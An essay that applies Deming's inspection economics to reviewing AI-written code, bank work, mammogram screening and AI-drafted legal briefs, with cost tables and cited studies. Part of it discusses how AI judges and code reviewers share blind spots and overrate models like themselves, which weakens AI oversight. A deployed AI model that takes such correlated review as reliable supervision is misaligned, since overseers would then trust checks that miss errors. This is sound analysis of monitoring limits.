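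The effect can be extreme for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The bank's error rate of one in 1,000 transactions, or 0.1%, would fall in the second group, so Deming's figure of one-half for its checkers isn't surprising.

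Reviewers miss defects partly because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's attention drifted while they searched for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They concluded that mind wandering was the main reason people missed the rarer targets. Habit can also contribute, because after a long run of finding nothing, people sometimes answer "nothing here" before they have finished looking.

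*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Nearly all of this research concerns images, so the size of the effect is much less certain for reading code or prose.

In the coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants caught a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the task came immediately after one with a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, so the true gap could be much smaller, but it suggests that one success may be enough for people to relax. Two-thirds of the experiment's tasks contained a defect of some kind. If rarity affects code reviewers as it affects baggage screeners, their detection rate in ordinary work, where most changes are fine, could be lower than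 39%.

A detection rate measured when defects were common may therefore be wrong for the all-or-none rule once defects are rare. Suppose the software team's reviewers catch 80% of defects when a tenth of the changes are bad, and the defect rate then falls to 4%. If they still caught 80%, a $30 check would prevent an average loss of $32, and full review would be barely worth its cost. If they now catch only 40%, the same check prevents an average loss of $16. At any steady defect rate, d is still a single number and the choice is still all or none, but as defects become rarer, full review stops being worth its cost sooner than the team expects.

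Adding reviewers helps less when defects are rare, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students did even worse, because voting amplifies errors that most people make.

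A more promising remedy is to make targets seem less rare. In a field experiment with 290 annotators, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells in the real work at 20% but mixed in test images with known answers and immediate feedback. Annotators missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work when half of the test images showed them than when a fifth did, but they also raised more false alarms.

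Planted defects could save the bank money. In 100,000 transactions with 100 real errors, checking 1,000 planted defects would cost $250, while each additional real error caught would save $500. But if the false-alarm rate rose by one percentage point, reviewers would query about 1,000 more correct transactions, and the savings could disappear if each query took a few minutes of staff time.

Planted defects also have to resemble the real ones. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for two kinds of rare letter and varied how often each appeared in test trials with feedback. The trials helped most with the kind that appeared in them most often. Planting security flaws may therefore do little to help a reviewer find time-zone mistakes. In breast screening, planted cases were no more effective than having two people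 read each image, according to the title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

### Careful reading of some or hurried reading of all

The rarity of defects changes the detection rate, but cost remains linear in the amount reviewed. Workload can make cost nonlinear, because k1 and d then depend on how much the team tries to read.

In this invented example, the software team has 250 reviewer-hours a week, which cost $15,000 at $60 an hour. It receives 1,000 changes a week, 5% of them defective, and an escaped defect still costs $1,000. A half-hour review catches 80% of defects, but a reviewer who has to finish in fifteen minutes skims and catches 30%.

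| Policy | Cost per review | Defects caught | Review cost | Escaped defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read none | – | 0 of 50 | $0 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Read all, 15 minutes each | $15 | 15 of 50 | $15,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Read a random half, 30 minutes each | $30 | 20 of 50 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $45,000 |
| Read all, 30 minutes each | $30 | 40 of 50 | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

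Reading half of the changes carefully takes the same number of hours as hurrying through all of them and catches five more defects, so with 250 hours, spot review is the best of the three available policies. Careful full review, shown in the last row, takes 500 hours. If the team can get those hours at the same price, careful full review is cheapest, and the all-or-none rule applies again.

This result holds only if halving the time per review more than halves the detection rate. Careful reading of half the changes catches 40% of all defects (half of 80%), so it beats the hurried policy only if a fifteen-minute review catches less than 40%. If reviewers find the most obvious half of the defects in the first fifteen minutes, a hurried review of every change catches 25 defects and brings the total down to $40,000.

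There is little direct evidence on which case is typical. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This gap is weaker evidence for slowing down than it looks, because the longer time includes fixing the defect and some participants may have slowed down only after noticing something odd.

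More time doesn't guarantee a closer reading either. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labeled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the more complex labeled code for up to 60% longer. But their eye movements, which tend to get shorter when people read in detail, were about the same length with and without the label. The study didn't measure how many defects participants found, so the extra time may have helped in a way that eye movements don't show. If it didn't, the label raises k1 without raising d.

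Fatigue can make partial review the best policy even for a reviewer with hours to spare. At a 5% defect rate, a $30 check breaks even if the reviewer catches 60% of defects, because it then prevents an average loss of $30. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of defects in the first ten changes of the day and 30% after that. Each of the first ten checks saves $10 on average, and each later one loses $15. The reviewer should stop after ten, although a fresh reviewer could profitably check the eleventh.

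## A cheap first check before the full review

A team whose reviewers are slow or tired can save their attention for the items that need it most. Deming described a two-stage scheme for this, already familiar from surveys of disease. A cheap test sorts all n items into acceptable and doubtful, and only the n2 doubtful ones get the expensive test, which he called the master test. He assumed that full inspection is already worth its cost, and that inspectors can make the cheap test strict enough that it never accepts an item the master test would reject.

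If the master test costs k1 and the cheap test costs k1', the average saving per item compared with full inspection is

k1 − k1' − k1·(n2/n)

In Deming's example, the master test costs $1.20, the cheap test costs 10 cents, and 40% of the items go on to the master test. Screening with the cheap test first saves $1.20 − $0.10 − $0.48 = $0.62 per item, about half the cost of full inspection.

The all-or-none rule allows this kind of partial review because the first check sorts the items into two piles, and the rule applies to each pile separately. All the defects are in the doubtful pile, so its defect rate is 2.5 times the average, while the accepted pile's rate is zero. The reviewer therefore checks every item in the doubtful pile and none in the accepted pile.

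The cheap test also lowers the break-even rate, because checking an item now costs an average of 58 cents instead of $1.20. The software team pays $30 for a review and $1,000 for an escaped defect. If a ten-cent AI check cleared 60% of the team's changes and never missed a defect, the average cost of review would fall from $30 to $12.10, and the break-even defect rate would fall from 3% to 1.2%. The team would then save money by reviewing some work that it now accepts unread.

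### When the cheap test passes a bad item

A cheap test that never misses a defect is rare. To find out what the misses cost, Deming suggested putting about 200 items through both tests and counting the results in a two-by-two table. He used the table to decide whether the cheap test could replace the master test altogether. The saving on the 200 items is then

M − C − (n12·k2 + n21·u)

where M and C are the costs of testing them all by the master and the cheap method. The n12 items that only the master test rejects would each cause a loss of k2 later. The n21 items that only the cheap test rejects are good parts thrown away, at a cost of u each.

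In the two-stage scheme, a doubtful item gets the master test before anybody throws it away. The cost of those tests, n2·k1, therefore replaces n21·u:

M − C − n2·k1 − n12·k2

Here is an invented table for the software team. An engineer and an AI reviewer separately check the same 200 changes, and the engineer's verdict counts as correct.

| | AI passes | AI flags |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer finds no defect | 160 | 30 |
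| Engineer finds a defect | 2 | 8 |

Having the engineer read every change costs $6,000. In the two-stage scheme, the AI costs $20, reading the 38 flagged changes costs $1,140, and the two misses cost $2,000. This saves $2,840, or about $14 a change.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the number of misses. Deming pointed out that the standard error of a small count is roughly its square root, so the count of two misses has a standard error of about 1.4. Five misses would eliminate the saving, and a reviewer that averages five misses in 200 items will still show two or fewer about one time in eight. In doubtful cases, Deming advised testing another 200 or 400 items and keeping the master test if the answer was still unclear.

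Even that is impractical for rare defects. Deming calculated that at a rate of one in 5,000, inspectors have to check 80,000 parts to find 16 bad ones, and the estimated rate still has a standard error of 25%. A team with such a low rate would have to plant defects to learn how many its first check misses. Any team also has to keep reading a small random sample of the changes the AI has passed, or it will learn about the misses only when they cause losses.

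### What AI code reviewers cost and catch

Automated tests are usually the first cheap check on code, but they miss many faults. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, studied AI-written fixes for Django, a widely used web framework. Of 6,973 fixes that passed the tests in a standard benchmark, 17% failed a stricter set of tests.

The researchers gave three Claude models 90 fixes that had passed the standard tests. Of these, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model reviewed every fix at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. The models could run the code and write their own tests.

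| Reviewer | Average price per review | Wrong fixes rejected, low effort | Wrong fixes rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 8.6 cents | 33% | 55% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.2 cents | 35% | 51% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.5 cents | 22% | 49% |

Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected correct fixes 27 times in 315 reviews, a false-alarm rate of about 9%. At these prices, there is little reason to economize on effort. If 3% of changes are defective, raising Opus's detection rate from 33% to 55% prevents an average loss of $6.60 per change, while the extra effort costs cents.

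These detection rates may be lower than they would be in ordinary work. All the wrong fixes had already passed one set of tests, so the easy mistakes were gone. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behavior that the stricter test checked.

A pass from Opus only about halves the odds that a change is defective. Among the changes it passes, the ratio of defective to good ones is (1 − d)/(1 − a) times the original ratio, or about half the original when d is 55% and a is 9%. Among the changes it flags, the ratio is d/a times the original, or about six times as high.

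Having people read only the flagged changes makes sense only if the defect rate is above break-even among the flagged changes and below it among the rest. For the software team, this is true when the defect rate across all changes is between about 0.5% and 5.9%. The next table gives the average cost per change, including ten cents for the AI, on the generous assumption that people catch every defect in the changes they read.

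| Defect rate | Read none | Read all | AI first, people read what it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $2.00 | $30.00 | $3.60 |
| 1% | $10.00 | $30.00 | $7.30 |
| 3% | $30.00 | $30.00 | $16.60 |
| 5% | $50.00 | $30.00 | $25.90 |
| 10% | $100.00 | $30.00 | $49.10 |

Sorting with an AI reviewer saves the most at the break-even defect rate, where full review and no review cost the same. At a defect rate of 10%, the unflagged pile is still about 5% defective, so people should read the unflagged pile too, and the AI review saves nothing. The all-or-none rule still holds at low and high defect rates, but there is a range between them where the team reads only what the AI flags, and a better AI reviewer widens that range.

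OpenAI applies similar arithmetic to each comment its code reviewer makes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give the value of a possible finding as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If verifying a comment costs v, a correct comment saves s, and a false alarm costs an additional f, the comment is worth making when its chance of being correct exceeds (v + f)/(s + f). When f is zero, this threshold is v/s, Deming's break-even rate for a single comment. If v and f are both $10, the reviewer should report a suspected bug that would cost $1,000 even when it has only a 2% chance of being right, but should be at least 80% sure of a style correction that would save $15.

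OpenAI nevertheless let its reviewer miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, because developers bypass a tool that wastes their time. In the formula, f should include this loss of trust. If each false alarm leads developers to ignore later comments worth $100, the threshold for the $1,000 bug rises from 2% to 10%.

The reviewer commented on 36% of the code changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, close to the 40% in Deming's example. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. An author can ignore a real bug or accept a trivial suggestion, so 46% is only a rough measure of how many comments were right. It doesn't measure how many bugs were in the other 64% of changes. Trębacz and colleagues tested for missed bugs, but only with problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They warn against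 treating a clean review as a guarantee, as a team would if its people read only the flagged changes.

### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Breast screening provides much better evidence on machine sorting. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. A trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to AI-supported reading, in which software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The examinations that scored 10 made up 7.2% of the total, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

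| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The radiologists' workload fell by 44.2%, almost the same as the 44.3% in the interim report on the first 80,000 women. The detection rates in the last row come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which also reports the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

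*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, helps explain why so few second readings were enough. It cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 extra cancers per 1,000 women, or one for every 2,300 second readings. In earlier studies of the same software, about a tenth of examinations scored 10, and these included 87% to 90% of the cancers that screening found and 45% of those it missed. If the share for cancers that only a second reader finds is between these figures, finding each one takes about 250 to 500 second readings among examinations that score 10 and at least 3,700 among the rest. Both groups still need a first reading.

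Dropping second readings can't explain why the AI group's radiologists found more cancers. The software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images, and radiologists could see every risk score. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to know when cancer was more likely, partly to use the prevalence effect to reduce missed cancers. The trial tested sorting, marks and visible scores together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

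Radiologists also often overruled the software. They had instructions to call back women in the highest-risk 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they called back only 39% of them. Automatically calling back all of these women would have produced many more false alarms.

The trial is strong evidence for letting a machine decide which items get a second human check, but it didn't test skipping the first check, because a radiologist read every image. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the researchers also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers would never have caused harm. The same review describes smaller studies in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. A person who reads after the AI may therefore catch fewer of its mistakes than their usual detection rate suggests.

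### Doing critical work twice

The second radiologist in the Swedish program could see the first one's assessment. Deming distrusted such arrangements. He described two doctors who agree on whether each patient has improved, perhaps because the younger one is afraid to contradict the older. He proposed that the doctors write down their opinions separately and compare them later.

For a bank's critical calculations, Deming wanted two people to do the same calculation without sharing their methods or results, and a machine to compare the answers. If each person makes one error in 1,000 calculations and the errors are independent, both will be wrong on only one calculation in a million. The machine misses even fewer errors, because it misses one only when both wrong answers match. If the answers differ, the work goes to someone who can resolve the difference.

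Deming added that both people should start from a clean, legible copy and stop at any figure they might misread, however long it takes to trace the original. Otherwise, both could enter a badly written 1 as a 7, and the machine would not detect the error because their entries matched.

Having a second person repeat the work doubles its cost, so Deming reserved this method for critical items. With AI, a second attempt may cost a few cents, but two models may share the same misreading, which neater writing won't fix.

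### Blind spots that models share

Let ρ be the correlation between two workers' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the workers always fail together. If each has an error rate p, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

p + ρ(1 − p)

When p is small, this is almost equal to ρ. Even a modest correlation therefore matters far more than the workers' individual accuracy.

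Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how strongly errors correlate among AI judges that picked the better of two responses. The average correlation was 0.21 for ten judges based on five smaller, openly available models, each with two styles of prompt. It was 0.56 for three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although each was right more than 90% of the time. Two of the leading models erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. When one was wrong, another was wrong about 60% of the time.

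The next table applies these correlations to the bank, where one transaction in 1,000 contains an error and an error that escapes review costs $500. It assumes the worst case, in which two wrong answers always match.

| Correlation | Errors that escape, per million transactions | Average loss per transaction | Most a duplicate is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 cents | 50 cents |
| 0.1 | 101 | 5 cents | 45 cents |
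| 0.21 | 211 | 11 cents | 39 cents |
| 0.56 | 560 | 28 cents | 22 cents |

At a correlation of 0.56, the comparison lets through 560 times as many errors as it would if the errors were independent. The duplicate loses more than half its value, but it is still worth having as a first check if it costs a few cents. The bank can't rely on it for the one-in-a-million accuracy Deming had in mind. Bank transactions are quite unlike the judges' task, so the correlation between errors there could be much higher or lower.

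Adding more duplicate judges doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues estimate that n judges provide as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between judges. The ten judges based on smaller models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, and the three leading models to about 1.4. At a correlation of 0.56, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, and its best single judge was more accurate than the whole panel.

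The correlation is just as harmful when one model reviews another's work. As Kim and colleagues explain, an AI judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks that answer as correct, so it overrates models weaker than itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Both groups found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models get better.

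A sorting scheme can look much better than it is when the reviewer shares the producer's blind spots. Suppose the software team tests its AI reviewer on mistakes that people have planted, and the reviewer catches 80% of them. With a 5% defect rate and the same false-alarm rate as before, the team expects to pay about $14 a change. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the mistakes its sister model actually makes, the true cost is about $33 a change, which is more than having people read everything. The team therefore has to build the two-by-two table from the producer's own defects.

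Switching to a different reviewer sometimes helps. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that a Claude model had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. At a 5% defect rate, a gain that size in detection would be worth $7 a change to the software team. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did about as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. A review by a cheaper model from another company was no better than a fresh review by Claude.

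The direction of review also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), the reviewing model could rewrite the code.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Codex GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Codex improved its own drafts almost as much as Claude did, and it made Claude's drafts worse. A wrong objection does less harm in Deming's scheme, because it only sends a good change to the master test.

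Using a stronger AI as the master test would remove people from both stages, but it may not correct many of the first check's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared cheap specialized judges with large language models and found that both tended to be wrong on the same items, so passing doubtful cases from the cheap judge to the expensive one gained little.

Some mistakes are invisible to every AI reviewer because the code lacks the information needed to recognize them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude found all five bugs of a familiar kind in every run. When detection required knowledge of the particular business, the rate ranged from 0% to 100%, even with four models from three families. In one function that used the wrong method to interpolate a rate, the AI flagged how the data were sorted in all five runs and declared the calculation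 correct. A test written from the specification can supply the missing knowledge and costs almost nothing per change. However, the tests in these experiments targeted the exact defects, and in ordinary work somebody has to think of the requirement first.

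## Putting a price on an escaped defect

A team can time its reviews to find k1 and use its records to estimate p. The escape cost, k2, is harder to estimate, because most of the loss comes later and often falls on other people. The software team's figure of $1,000 is invented, and many real teams have little more than a guess. A wrong figure matters because the break-even rate is inversely proportional to k2. With a $30 check, a team that puts k2 at $1,000 will stop reviewing once the defect rate drops below 3%. If the true cost is $10,000, it should continue until the rate drops below 0.3%.

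### What the escape cost contains

In the formula, k2 covers only the cost of repair. Elsewhere in the chapter, Deming listed other costs of bad parts, including scrap, spare stock, warranty claims and, eventually, lost reputation and sales. He also thought that workers who keep receiving defective half-finished items lose the will to do their own part well, which causes more defects. For a faulty code change, the costs might include the engineers' time to find and fix the fault, rework on everything built on it, compensation to customers, and lost business from customers who leave.

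Deming estimated that k2, the cost of an escaped defect, rises perhaps tenfold with each stage of production, and that correcting an office error several stages later can cost 20, 50 or 100 times as much as correcting it at the start. If a check costs $30 and k2 rises from $100 to $1,000 to $10,000 over three stages, the break-even defect rate falls from 30% to 3% to 0.3%. He recommended building products from subassemblies and inspecting and repairing each one before it went further.

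A legal brief can go through similar stages. Damien Charlotin's database of court rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes a 2025 insurance case in which lawyers used AI tools to outline a brief. Colleagues at two law firms copied the outline's false citations and quotations into the version they filed, and nobody verified them. Checking them in the outline would have been quick, but after the filing the two firms had to pay $31,100.

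Deming thought that once a defective product reaches the customer, repairs and replacements are only a small part of the loss. The rest is lost future business from that customer and from everyone who hears the complaint, a loss he said could be enormous and was impossible to estimate. He had already warned in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) that cost-benefit analysis has serious limitations. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on it in 1949, they would have decided against learning statistical quality control.

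That view is awkward for someone whose inspection rule compares two costs. Deming could leave customers out of the formula because the factory tested every finished product before shipping it. AI output often reaches users without such a test.

### Using the rule with a range

A manager only needs to know whether k2 is above or below the cost of finding one defect, which is k1/p with perfect reviewers. The table applies this comparison to Deming's own cases.

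| Case | Estimated escape cost | Escape cost at which the decision changes |
|---|---|---|
| Television circuits | $30 | $2,000 |
| Coated rods | $15 | $7.07 |
| Subassemblies | $780 | $1,200 |
| Car engines, 2% defective | $960 | $1,000 |
| Bank transactions, checkers find half of the errors | $500 | $500 |

The television manufacturer could have underestimated k2, the cost of an escaped defect, by a factor of 60 and still been right to stop testing. For the engines and the bank, a small error in k2 could change the decision, but a wrong choice so close to break-even would cost little.

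If the plausible range for k2 includes the point where the decision changes, the team should use the average cost of an escaped defect rather than the typical cost. Suppose, for illustration, that the software team's $1,000 average consists of $300 for repair, $200 for rework, and $500 for a 1% chance of a $50,000 outage. Most escaped defects would then cost $500, but the rare outages would account for half of the average.

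| Chance that an escaped defect causes an outage | Average escape cost | Break-even rate with a $30 check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $550 | 5.5% |
| 1% | $1,000 | 3% |
| 5% | $3,000 | 1% |

A team with a 2% defect rate should review nothing in the first two cases and everything in the third. Its records may not be enough to decide, because a team that has seen 20 defects escape without an outage can't tell whether an escaped defect has a 1% or a 5% chance of causing one.

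If the team has no idea of the odds, it can compare the losses from the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary review wastes at most $30 a change. The loss from skipping reviews that were needed has no fixed limit, and at a 2% defect rate it would be $370 a change if the average escape cost were $20,000. This is a reason to review when in doubt, provided the team has enough reviewers.

### Fabricated legal citations

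Court rulings on AI-drafted briefs are an unusually good public record of what escaped defects cost. Here, each citation is an item, and it is defective if the case doesn't exist or doesn't match its reference. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The best version, from mid-2024, fabricated 1.23% of its citations, while GPT-5.1, from late 2025, fabricated 6.57%. Both figures exclude real cases that the model misquoted or misdescribed.

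The review cost has to be partly assumed. In *Williams v. Honl* (Lagesen, 2026), an Oregon appeals court awarded $8,044.25 for about 23 hours of work by a lawyer and an assistant, or roughly $350 an hour. If looking up a citation takes six minutes, which is a guess, each check costs about $35.

Three Oregon cases give different figures for k2. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), the same appeals court fined a lawyer $500 for each fabricated citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law. In *Williams*, six of the nine cases in the brief were cited for quotations or propositions they didn't support, so the award comes to about $1,340 per faulty case. *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* involved 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The court used the *Ringo* formula to set a fine of $15,500, and the opponents' costs and fees were $94,704.38 (Mealey's,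 *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees*, 2026). The fine, costs and fees together come to about $4,790 per fault.

| Losses counted | Escape cost per fault | Break-even rate with a $35 check |
|---|---|---|
| *Ringo*, fine only | $500 | 7.0% |
| *Williams*, opponent's fees | $1,340 | 2.6% |
| *Couvrette*, fine, costs and fees | $4,790 | 0.7% |

At GPT-5.1's defect rate of 6.57%, checking every citation is clearly worth the cost in the second and third rows and falls just short in the first. At 1.23%, it is worth the cost only in the third. The decision depends more on the escape cost when the model is better.

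*Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-drafted briefs because they stand to lose more by skipping the check. The *Ringo* fine alone would barely justify six minutes of checking, even if courts noticed every fake, so the argument depends on other losses, such as the opponent's fees and damage to the lawyer's career. In one federal appeal, the court removed the lawyer from the case and refused to pay for the work, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

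In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) knew of no empirical estimate of how much a wrong citation costs relative to an unnecessary review, and tried ratios of 1, 5 and 10. The Oregon figures give ratios of about 14, 38 and 137. These are probably too high for an average escaped fake, because a fake that nobody notices costs the lawyer nothing. If courts caught only one in ten fakes and the rest did no harm, every break-even rate in the table would be ten times as high.

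Even among the faults that courts catch, costs vary widely. Of 18 cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database from late April and early May 2026, half list no payment, although some of those were still open. The other half cost the lawyers at least $1,000 each, and the largest payment was $17,200. The average across all 18 was about $2,300.

A six-minute lookup also misses many faults. The Oregon Judicial Department requires people who use AI for court filings to verify that each case exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that any paraphrase is reasonable. The last step requires reading the case. Demir cites a count of 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 933 of which involved citing a real authority for something it didn't support. If careful reading takes 15 minutes, k1 rises to $87.50 and the break-even rates become two and a half times as high. Software could do some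 of the simpler checks, since four of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested as search agents found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases and mismatched names.

### A lost $12 million claim

In *Couvrette*, the fine and fees were only part of the loss. Joanne Couvrette was suing her two brothers for $12 million and control of the family's winery, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. In December 2025, the judge dismissed her claims with prejudice, meaning she can't bring them again. He called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", so its losses are a poor estimate of the average cost of an escaped defect.

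A lawyer can instead ask how likely such an outcome must be before checking is worthwhile. Suppose that the three briefs contained 100 citations and quotations and that Couvrette had a 5% chance of winning the full $12 million. Checking everything would have cost $3,500, and her claim would have had an expected value of $600,000. Checking would pay if the chance of such an outcome was above 3.2% when the lawyers counted only the $110,204 in fines, costs and fees, or above 0.5% when they also counted their client's loss. The escape cost therefore depends on whose losses the lawyers count.

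The cost of an escaped defect also depends on how people respond to it. The lead lawyer in *Couvrette* removed the false material and refiled without explaining what had happened, which the judge described as an attempted cover-up. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) contrasts this with another Oregon case, in which a firm promptly admitted to two fake citations and took corrective steps that satisfied the court. Some of the loss in *Couvrette* was a penalty for how the lawyers and their client responded, and they could have avoided that part by responding differently, even without the six-minute lookups.

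### Defects too rare to measure

When defects are rare and very expensive, p becomes as hard to establish as k2. A team needs about 16/p checks to estimate p with a standard error of 25%, as in Deming's example of 80,000 checks at one in 5,000. Those checks cost 16·k1/p. If the process is near its break-even rate, p is k1/k2, so the estimate costs 16·k2, as much as 16 escaped defects, however cheap each check is. That is $16,000 for the software team, but $160 million if an escaped defect costs $10 million.

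Suppose a check costs $10 and an escaped defect costs $10 million, so checking breaks even at a defect rate of one in a million. A team that has never found such a defect might hope to use a long clean record to justify stopping the checks. If the defect rate is p, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). The team wants this chance to be no more than 5% at the break-even rate, so np has to be about 3. It therefore needs about 3 million clean checks, which cost $30 million, three times the loss it is trying to avoid. At 1,000 items a week, they would take 58 years.

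Even a process that should pass could easily fail this test. If its true defect rate is half the break-even rate, it has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million checks without a defect.

Deming also questioned whether the process was still the same at the end of his 80,000 parts as at the beginning. An AI model is unlikely to stay the same for even one of those 58 years, so past inspections can hardly ever justify stopping when the stakes are this high relative to the cost of a check. Orsini's rules for unpredictable quality require full inspection whenever k2 is at least 1,000 times k1, whether or not the process has changed.

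Full inspection could still be a terrible use of money. If the true defect rate is one in 100 million, each $10 check prevents an average loss of 10 cents, and the team will probably never learn that the rate is so low. The team has to base its decision on other knowledge of how the work can go wrong.

For extremely rare defects, Deming recommended measuring the parts instead of counting the bad ones. An inspector might measure four consecutive parts 25 times a day and plot the results on control charts. If a dimension drifts toward its limit, the inspector can see it before any part is defective. A software team could similarly track how close each release comes to running out of memory. Fabricated citations give no such warning, because a cited case either exists or doesn't.

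### Where the average misleads

Some losses can't be reversed. In *Williams*, Chief Judge Lagesen observed that the time taken from the other side was "irretrievable" but "compensable", so the court could put a price on it. Often no such price exists, for instance when a faulty change deletes the only copy of customers' medical records. Irreversible losses also make it dangerous to learn by experiment. A team that stops reviewing help text can watch for complaints and start again if there are too many. It can't do that with a change that might delete the records, because they would already be gone when the first complaint arrived.

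A single fault can also affect many items at once. Suppose a model converts batches of 1,000 web pages, 1% of pages are defective on average, and each defective page costs $1,000. If the defects are independent, nearly every batch will have defects costing between $4,000 and $16,000. If the model instead gets every page wrong in one batch out of a hundred and makes no errors in the rest, that one batch costs $1 million. The average cost is $10,000 a batch in both cases, so it doesn't show the risk of a million-dollar loss. The cost per page may also change when a whole batch fails, because a thousand simultaneous failures can overwhelm the people who handle complaints, though one correction might repair every page.

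If each check costs $30, the average defect rate in both versions is below the 3% break-even rate, so a team that looked only at the average would read no pages. In the version where whole batches fail, the team could prevent almost the entire loss by reading one page from each batch, at a cost of $30 per batch.

The average loss is also a poor guide for an owner who couldn't survive the worst case. A company worth $12 million might release 1,000 changes a week, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss. The average loss is $10 a change, so a $12 check that reliably prevented it would fail Deming's test. But without checks, the company has about a 5% chance of such a loss within a year and a 40% chance within ten. An insurer could spread the risk over hundreds of similar companies, but a single company might fail before its losses averaged out.

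One standard adjustment is to value money by its logarithm, so that losing half of one's wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth. For a small chance of losing L out of total wealth W, the adjusted escape cost is

W · ln(W / (W − L))

For this company, the $10 million loss counts as about $21.5 million. The average adjusted loss is $21.50 per change, so the $12 check is worth buying. The adjustment makes almost no difference for a loss that is small compared with W.

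Expected cost is still a good guide to frequent small losses. If the software team reads nothing and 2% of its changes are defective, about 1,040 defects escape in a year, give or take 32. At $1,000 each, the annual loss will nearly always be within about 6% of the average. The team can safely plan around that average as long as the defects are independent and none could bankrupt the company.

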